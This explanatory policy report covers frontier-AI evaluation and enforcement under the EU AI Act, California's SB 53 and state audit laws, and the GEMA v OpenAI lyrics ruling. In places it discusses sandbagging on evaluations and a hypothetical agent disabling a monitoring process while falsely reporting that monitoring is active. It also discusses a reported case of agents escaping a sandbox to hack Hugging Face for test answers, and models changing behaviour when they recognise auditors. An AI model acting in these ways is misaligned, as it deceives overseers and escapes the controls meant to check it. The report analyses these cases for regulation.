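Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate these models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. It is hard to meet both requirements at once, because a protocol becomes standard only after testers have agreed on it, and by then researchers may have found a better one. For now, the Code of Practice supplies most of the detail on how to test.

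### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code after a broad consultation, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, expands on Article 55. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

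Signatories promise to put a model on the market only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. To do this, they define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Every signatory therefore has to claim that its own model lacks the capabilities that define some tier, and support that claim with evaluations.

Appendix 3 governs those evaluations. They must be valid within the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Appendix 3.2 deals with elicitation. It requires "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that do two things:

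- "minimise the risk of under-elicitation"
- "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations (e.g. sandbagging)"

The appendix suggests giving the model more computation while it answers, supplying it with tools, refining the prompts, and fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of examples). At a minimum, the developer must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" and test the model with the kind of tools and surrounding software that the developer expects users to have.

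Samwald and colleagues count it as deception when a model detects an evaluation and underperforms in it. The drafters were therefore clearly aware that this behavior makes a clean test record ambiguous, but they did not specify how to solve the problem.

### Showing that a test was good enough

Suppose a developer sets a tier for help with biological weapons, which a model reaches if it solves 60% of a set of laboratory problems (all figures here are invented). The ordinary version of the model, which refuses many of the questions, solves 12%. A version without the refusals solves 35%, or 46% with search tools and more time to reason. Fine-tuning raises this to 51%, and doubling the fine-tuning effort adds only one more point. The developer reports that the model can solve about 52% of the problems and has not reached the tier.

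The Code would require the developer to document much of this. In its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, the developer must give all the relevant results and explain how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also keep a record of why it chose any method it relies on to comply. An inspector could use these records to check which versions the developer tested, how long the work took, and whether someone else can reproduce the scores.

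The inspector might first dispute the developer's assumption about the attacker. The developer may have matched the skill of a single biology graduate working for a month, when a better-equipped group is also plausible. For cybersecurity, Samwald and colleagues describe one class of attacker in detail, as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. They give no similar figures for the people whose elicitation skills a tester has to match, so the developer's choice of scenario largely determines how hard it must try to elicit the model's capabilities.

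The levelling-off at 52% is also open to dispute. It shows that more of the same fine-tuning would add little, but another method might still add a lot. When Calderon and colleagues supplied the original passage, for instance, they found facts that models had failed to give in reply to direct questions. The inspector could name such a method and ask why the developer did not use it.

Sandbagging is harder for either side to argue about. The developer could truthfully say that it read the model's chain of thought and found no sign of holding back, and that fine-tuning did not produce a sudden jump in the score. The inspector could truthfully reply that auditors at the UK's AI Security Institute looked for sandbagging and could not reliably detect it. The duty is to minimise the risk with techniques that are at least state-of-the-art, so the developer may have complied even though nobody knows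 whether the model was underperforming.

The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If one transcript in a hundred contained a sign of sandbagging, there would be about a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99^5) of finding one in five samples. An inspector would need 299 samples for a 95% chance. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like but too few to search for rare behaviour, so in a case like this the AI Office should ask for the "sufficiently large number" of further samples it is entitled to request.

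The inspector's best chance of winning the argument is to run a better test. If the model scores 65% when the inspector tests it, it has reached the tier, and the developer's conclusion was wrong. This does not prove that the developer broke its promise. If the inspector used a technique published after the developer's test, the developer could have met the standard at the time and still missed the ability. If the inspector also gets 52%, that gives the developer some support, but both tests may have failed for the same reason.

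### Outside evaluators and their access

Developers who sign the Code must also have independent external evaluators test the model before it goes on the market. The Code allows two exceptions, one of which applies when a developer has searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer may then proceed, but must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

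The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences, and the developer must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is greater. The earlier model may have gone on sale before the Code existed and never gone through the Code's full process. A low score can therefore exempt a model from outside testing even if the score is low because the model was sandbagging. The benchmarks must meet the Code's standards for elicitation, which reduces this danger to the extent that those standards work.

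Where the duty applies, outside evaluators are to have adequate access "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". Activations are the model's internal activity, gradients measure how small changes inside the model would alter its output, and logits are the raw scores it turns into probabilities for the next word. Where appropriate, evaluators should also get the chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. This is much more access than most outside testers have had, and it would allow them to use probes.

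The Code's glossary weakens the promise. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. It defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best. A company could therefore argue that the access it gives is appropriate because its competitors give the same.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more precise definition of the word. It considers evaluators' access to the model, the information they receive about it, and the time they get, and proposes three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the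 probabilities of words. White-box access is full access, including gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model.

| Level | Access and information | Matching term in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | Best practice | Minor updates, or new models that pose low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | State of the art | Releases with significant jumps in capability |
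| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or when the decision to release depends on the results |

If Charnock and colleagues are right about current best practice, a developer could call AL1 appropriate, and its outside evaluators would then be unable to run internal tests. AL2 may not be enough for Appendix 3.2, because the appendix lists fine-tuning as a way to elicit abilities and Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning under white-box access. An evaluator at AL2 would have to rely on the developer for fine-tuning. Their criteria seem to favour AL3 more often than the label "more innovative" suggests, because every release under the Code depends on a risk decision that takes evaluations into account.

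The levels have no legal force, and Charnock and colleagues expect the standards behind them to change. They also acknowledge that with wider access, an evaluator could work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words, or leak a method for getting past its safeguards, and that the developer would need staff to supervise the work. They think companies can manage these risks with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and on-site reading rooms, as other industries do.

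Outside evaluators have also had little time to test models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is far less than 20 business days, though the Commission could not yet enforce Article 55 at the time.

### What the Commission can do

Enforcement usually begins with a request for a provider's documentation, which the European Commission can make under *Article 91* of the AI Act. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of the request. If the reply is insufficient to assess compliance, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the board of member states, and it can appoint outside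 experts to do the testing.

Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface, "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This left open how far officials could look inside a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. The Commission can ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have, and more. This may include access to the weights and the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is using it.

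On paper, then, officials can obtain at least AL3 access, even when the developer's chosen evaluators had only AL1. They could, for example, repeat Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, which removed the activity linked to recognising a test. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record its tests. A developer that could read the questions might train the model to answer them safely, which would make them unreliable for later tests.

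The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider concerned, or with other providers, over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. These checks are sensible, though people who have tested the largest models will often have done so under contract to the companies that make them.

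Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider reduce a model's risk if the Commission's evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate. A serious concern is easier to establish than a dangerous ability, so the Commission can act before it settles what the model knows. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows it to keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement, based on a first look at the evidence.

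Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Article 101 of the Act requires the European Commission to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds for a fine include breaching the Act's substantive duties, such as those in Article 55, refusing access for an evaluation, and supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

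The procedural grounds are likely to be easier to prove. The Commission can check whether a company handed over the weights by the deadline without any theory of what a model knows. To fine a company for poor elicitation, it would have to establish what the state of the art was on the day of the test, that the company fell below it, and that the company was at least negligent in doing so. The rule on misleading information also gives companies a reason to word their reports carefully. "We ran these tests and obtained these scores" is a safer statement than "the model lacks this ability", and closer to what the evidence supports.

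### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

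Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies. Mondaq's more detailed account suggests that this figure refers to the requests about training data, so probably fewer companies had to answer questions about their safety tests. The Commission has not named any of the recipients, and a request is not a finding that a company broke the law.

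After incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted outside their permitted limits, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models, as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites a report by the technology site Heise. The Commission can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, whose appointment Verdict reports in *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

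### How well a state-of-the-art clause works

The main argument for the clause is that the tests it requires can change as methods improve, without a change in the law. If legislators had written the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge into Article 55 in 2024, companies would still have to run them, despite the doubts about the answer key. Under the clause, companies have to replace a test when a better one comes along. Samwald and colleagues list a material improvement in evaluation methods among the reasons for updating a report on a model that is already on sale. The computation threshold in Article 51 is far easier to check, but it stays at 10^25 until the Commission amends it.

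Somebody still has to decide when a new method has become the state of the art. An inspector could fairly place the Jacobian lens at the forefront of research, since it can help to show whether a model has recognised a test. A rival developer could object that Anthropic tried it mainly on its own model and that outsiders have replicated only some of the results. The error in the Apollo probe's published code showed that such caution is reasonable, but a company that waits for thorough confirmation of every method will always be behind the forefront of research.

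Critics can also object that companies help to write the standard they have to meet. The Code's definitions support this objection more for some duties than for others. Best practice is whatever providers accept as best, so they largely control the duties that require only "appropriate" measures, such as the access they give to outsiders. The duty on elicitation in Appendix 3.2 refers directly to the state of the art, which the Code defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Universities and government institutes contribute to that forefront, so companies cannot lower it simply by agreeing among themselves to do little.

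The companies that sell the largest models indirectly influence which testing methods are developed. Outsiders can develop and check methods for these models only with access to their internals, and the companies decide how much access to give. If access remains at AL1, most of the evidence about which internal tests work on these models will come from the companies themselves. The Commission's own evaluations could change this if it publishes enough about its methods for other researchers to use them.

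A more basic objection is that the best available method may not be good enough. The clause compares a company's test with other tests, so a company can comply by using the best detector of sandbagging even if it misses most cases. Requiring perfect tests would not help, because nobody could comply. The Code partly answers the objection by separating the quality of the test from the decision to release the model. Signatories must leave a safety margin between the measured result and the level of risk they consider unacceptable, and Samwald and colleagues specifically say this margin should account for under-elicitation.

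They do not say how large the margin should be. In the invented example, the model scored 52% against a limit of 60%, which leaves eight points. That might be enough if the testers' prompts were slightly worse than an attacker's. But if the model was deliberately concealing an ability to solve 90% of the problems, the margin would need to be 38 points, and the developer could not release any model that scored above 22%.

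## California's frontier model law and the state audit laws that followed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", the term American legislators use for the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers must publish a testing plan, follow it and describe the results truthfully, but they can choose which tests to use, whereas the European Union requires them to use the best methods available. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit.

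### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. In it, the company must explain, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it checks whether a model has reached them, and how it uses outside assessors. The law does not set these thresholds or specify any tests.

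When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to whichever authority is appropriate.

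Finally, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

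The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer on four grounds:

- It failed to publish or submit a document that meets the law's requirements.
- It made a prohibited false or misleading statement.
- It failed to report an incident.
- It broke its own framework.

All four concern what the company wrote or did, so a company does not break SB 53 merely because its model contains the knowledge needed to make a weapon. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could owe it.

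Suppose a framework promises that the company will test every new model on 300 laboratory problems and hold back any model that solves at least 60% of them. The Attorney General can use the company's records to check whether it ran all 300 problems and whether it released a model that scored 64%. If a model scored 40% because it was sandbagging, the company has still kept its promise. METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, a guide by a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, notes that the commitments in a framework are legally binding. That makes precise promises enforceable, but gives companies a reason to make vague ones that are hard to breach, such as a promise only to "consider appropriate evaluations".

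The ban on false statements comes closer to depending on what the model knows. Suppose a company writes that its model cannot give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and a university team then obtains such help. The statement was false, but the ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A court would therefore have to consider what the company knew when it made the statement, such as which tests it had run and whether its staff had warned that the tests were weak. Emails, test records and testimony can show this. SB 53 makes testimony more likely by protecting employees who assess these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

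A statement can also mislead when every number in it is correct. In the previous section's example, a developer could publish the 35% its model scored without search tools or fine-tuning and leave out the 52% it scored with them. The state could prove the omission from the developer's files.

The law does not count a risk from information a model provides if that information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than such a model. Investigators therefore have to look outside the model to decide whether this exclusion applies. It would probably cover a method that a model recites from one published paper, but would be more open to dispute if the model had assembled the method from a dozen papers.

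### The clause on deceptive models

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and only the fourth doesn't require death, injury or catastrophic harm. News reports about the law often leave it out. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" "to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

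The law does not define deceptive techniques. If the phrase refers to observable acts, such as forging a log or hiding a file, system records would be enough to prove them. If it requires the model to have believed it was conveying something false, investigators need evidence of what the model believed. A chain of thought that set out the plan would be strong evidence, but its absence would show little. The lie detectors that read a model's internal activity performed poorly on models trained to lie.

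Message records can show whether the model directed the deception at the developer. Deception directed only at a customer would not meet this part of the definition.

The word "to" in "to subvert" could refer to a purpose or merely to an effect. Logs would show the effect, for example that monitoring stopped. To investigate the purpose, researchers could repeat the task with one change, so that the process the model had switched off was now unrelated to monitoring. If the model then left the process running, it was probably responding to the monitoring in the original task. That response might still be a learned reflex with no plan behind it, a possibility that Smith and colleagues raised about other apparent lies.

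The exception for evaluations is easier to apply, as long as the developer wrote down the purpose of its test beforehand. Developers often provoke deception to study it, and requiring them to report every successful experiment would make little sense.

To show a materially increased catastrophic risk, someone must compare the risk before and after the incident, but the law gives no baseline. Useful evidence would include how often the model repeats the behaviour, what it had access to at the time, and whether it could have caused harm on the scale the law describes.

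### A deception or a mistake

Suppose a developer has a model maintain its computers and asks it to stop any redundant processes. The model stops a process called log-sync and reports that all monitoring is still active. But log-sync was the only process that sent the model's commands to the safety team, so the team can't see those commands for six hours. During that time, the model has access to the weights of an unreleased successor. The model had earlier read an outdated settings file that named a different process as the main monitor, so it may have believed its report.

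The case clearly meets part of the definition, because the developer received the false report, its monitoring stopped, and the model was doing ordinary work rather than taking part in an evaluation. Whether the model used a deceptive technique depends on how "deceptive technique" is read. On the first reading, it may be enough that the report was false and concealed a gap in the monitoring. On the second, it matters whether the model believed the settings file.

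The only reason given in the model's chain of thought is that log-sync "looks redundant". This could be an honest mistake, or the model could be leaving out its real reason. The investigators therefore repeat the task 100 times with the outdated file and 100 times with a corrected one. If the model stops log-sync 80 times with the old file and twice with the new one, the outdated file probably caused the mistake. If the figures are 80 and 75, the file explains very little and deception becomes more likely, though the model might just be careless about what it switches off. It might also recognise the repeated runs as a test and behave differently.

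The same uncertainty affects how much the incident adds to catastrophic risk. If the model made a mistake, the company can remove most of the added risk by correcting the file, but the incident is much more alarming if the model deliberately hid from its monitors while it had access to another model's weights. A company that favours the first explanation can therefore argue that the incident does not meet two parts of the definition.

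The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. SB 53 does not specify whether that is the day the company notices the gap in monitoring or the day it concludes that the model was deceptive. If it is the latter, a company that never investigated might never have to report. The cautious course is to report at once and amend later, which the law allows. The report is exempt from California's public records law, but it must state why the event qualifies, so the company would have to put in writing that its model may have deceived it.

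Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise this design because a developer may need to investigate an incident to know whether it must be reported, even though reports are meant to start investigations. They propose that companies report unexpected events, signs of advanced capabilities in fields such as biology, and failures of safety or security. Deception would still trigger a report but would no longer be necessary for one. Under their rule, the company in the example would have to report the loss of monitoring whatever the model believed.

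### The Hugging Face attack

Arnold and Llerena had in mind a real incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test.

That month, Arnold and Llerena wrote that it was unclear whether the agents had been deceptive, because public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions. They considered the last part of the definition the hardest to satisfy. The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries. Autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability.

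Arnold and Llerena thought the exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking within a controlled environment. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, because the exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer.

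California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so their laws would not clearly have required a report either.

California has also sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November, alleging unfair or fraudulent business practices and a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single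 it out over a challenge that every major AI company has identified. A court can examine these allegations without deciding whether any agent meant to deceive anyone.

OpenAI has asked California to amend the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Officials could check whether a company had such monitoring far more easily than whether a model had been deceptive.

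### What California left out

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what disappeared between them:

- annual audits by independent assessors
- the ability to shut a model down completely
- safety requirements that applied before training began
- a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents
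- penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation

If that computing power cost $500 million, for example, the old maximum would have been $50 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

An early version of SB 53 also required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the new profession of AI auditors time to grow. The final law does not require these audits.

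AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the law the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues more specifically that without robust outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right for the duty to follow a framework, because the Attorney General sees only what a company publishes and what its employees report, so he might never learn that a company had quietly skipped a promised test.

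The other reading is that California sensibly waited for evidence. After the veto, Newsom convened experts whose work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and its principle of "trust but verify". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to start with structured transparency and build the evidence that later regulation will need. The tests are still unsettled, so legislators had good reason not to prescribe any in 2025.

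That reason does not explain all the omissions. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised even when nobody knows how good the tests are, and the Assembly committee's concern about this kind of audit was a shortage of auditors. Waiting for evidence also makes sense only if the state collects it in the meantime, but the law defined incidents so narrowly that California had no clear right to a report on the Hugging Face attack, probably the most informative event of the law's first year. Newsom also objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, but this does not distinguish the two bills, because SB 53 is limited to very large models too.

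### "Trust but verify"

The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published the fullest defence of California's approach, *Trust but Verify*, on 10 November 2026. In it, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that governments face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. California trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify their claims.

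SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue, but the law gives neither the right to test a model or inspect its weights, as the European Commission can. Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, though his office says the company has still not answered its detailed questions.

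Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also note that officials still have choices to make, such as how detailed a framework should be. This choice may be important, since a detailed framework gives the Attorney General more promises to enforce.

The report discloses that several contributors have since changed jobs. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now at Anthropic, another works for the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show how often the same people move between the companies and the institutions that are supposed to check them, though they don't refute the report's argument.

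### What the new auditors would certify

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Only registered auditors may offer or conduct an AI audit, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains. The coalition campaigns for such rules and advised legislators on them.

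Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual outside audits starting in 2028. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) calls it the first American law to require safety auditors. New York's RAISE Act, passed the year before, has no such requirement.

Newsom also asked experts whether California should require audits. On 18 November they recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the experts want to cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and let the state order an emergency shutdown. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

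| Measure | What the auditor examines | Standard | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | Safety and risk of AI systems | Standards that working groups have yet to write | Criteria for auditors due by 1 May 2027 |
| AB 1405, California | Compliance with state law | The state law concerned | Main work on the register due by 1 December 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | The developer's safety practices | Apparently, in large part, the developer's own framework | Annual audits from 2028 |
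| RAISE Act, New York | No compulsory audit | None | Not applicable |
| November proposals, California | Safety, from training to deployment | Baseline standards that the state would set | Needs legislation |

An audit certificate could therefore mean that a company followed its own framework or that its model is safe. The developer in the earlier example promised to hold back any model that solved 60% of its laboratory problems. Documents can support an auditor's finding that the company set the problems, recorded a score of 40% and followed its rule. An auditor who certifies that the model is safe is also claiming that the 40% reflects the model's real ability, which no document can establish.

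Transparency Coalition likens the new auditors to accounting firms. The comparison works for the first kind of certificate. An accountant who doubts a cash balance can ask the bank to confirm it, but an AI auditor who doubts a low score has nobody comparable to ask. Accountants also work to detailed standards. The coalition names only one generally recognised framework for AI risk, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2023, and it is voluntary. There is still no standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier model, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

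### What evaluators doubt

In KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to make evaluation results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results get less accurate as systems become more complex.

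They still see some value in the work. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, considers evaluations among the best available evidence on model safety.

A model may also behave differently with an auditor than with its users. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same task and changed only who the models were told they were talking to. With employees of AI companies, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. The reasoning of newer models no longer shows this, so an auditor is less likely to notice the change in behaviour.

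Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release, but got four. It had already narrowed its assessment. According to AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

### Who pays, and who lets the auditor in

Auditors who depend on a company for their next contract have a reason to avoid upsetting it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard from evaluators that they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pool money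 for evaluations, an idea Anthropic has endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

Pooled money would remove only part of the pressure. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their products without charging for all the computing power it uses. It acknowledges that this benefit and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people who work there. Experts without such ties are hard to find in a field of a few dozen organisations.

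Putting auditors inside the companies would give them better access but might make these ties stronger. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture for the first arrangement of this kind, with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies under a separate business relationship. Lilian Edwards, a legal scholar, told Krywko that embedding auditors was a recipe for "cultural capture", in which they adopt the company's point of view. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, shares this worry, but he also thinks auditors need access to staff more than to documents. Keeping auditors outside the company would make that access harder to get.

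Requiring audits by law would strengthen auditors' position, but it could also encourage companies to do the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that assessors may then find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

California's experts propose that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Assignment would stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor, and the risk of losing their licence would discourage auditors from being too accommodating. But unless the law also set minimums for time and access, a state-assigned auditor could still get only four days and no access to the model's weights.

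## Copyright and text held in a model's weights

In November 2025, two courts ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights contained copies of works it was trained on. The High Court in London found that Stability AI's image model contained no such copies, while the Munich Regional Court found that two of OpenAI's language models did contain them.

Copyright lets the owner of a work control who copies it. If a model's weights contain a song, every server that holds the weights also holds a copy of the song, even if no user asks for it. If the weights don't contain the song, the owner can object only to the copies the developer made for training or to particular outputs.

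### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The songs included Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The Munich Regional Court had to decide whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o reproduced the lyrics, under section 16 of the German Copyright Act, in their weights as well as in their answers.

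OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained the models on the lyrics. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) describes GEMA's argument that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple questions. According to Mondaq's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement Of Song Lyrics 'Memorised' By ChatGPT*, a claimant can demonstrate memorisation by showing that the model repeatedly gives the same or a very similar answer to simple prompts. The model must do this without searching online, since a chatbot that can search might copy the lyrics from a website. The court also found that the models gave the word fragments in the memorised lyrics very high probabilities, often close to 100%.

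OpenAI replied that the weights reflect only how words relate to each other, as learned from all the model's training text. It called the output of training text "a rare bug" that it was working to fix. The court rejected both arguments. It saw no need to settle how memorisation works, because the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model and thus embodied". According to the law firm CMS, the court also thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters. In one example, fifteen words of a lyric were enough for an infringement. Lyrics that the model had partly garbled also infringed.

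OpenAI also relied on the European Union's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works in order to analyse them by computer. The court held that a lasting copy in the finished model does not serve that purpose. Commentators disagree about how much training the exception still covers. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, writes that it covers preparing the training data but not training the model itself. Open Future (2025), in *GEMA v OpenAI*, interprets the judgment as allowing training that does not lead to memorisation. If Open Future is right, whether training was lawful depends on what the model memorised. A developer cannot know that in advance, and might later have to show that the model memorised nothing.

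The court granted most of what GEMA asked for, including an injunction and damages, but rejected a claim that OpenAI had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) notes that the judges saw no need to refer the matter to the EU Court of Justice. The ruling came from a court of first instance, so it was open to appeal and does not bind other German courts.

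### Photographs in London

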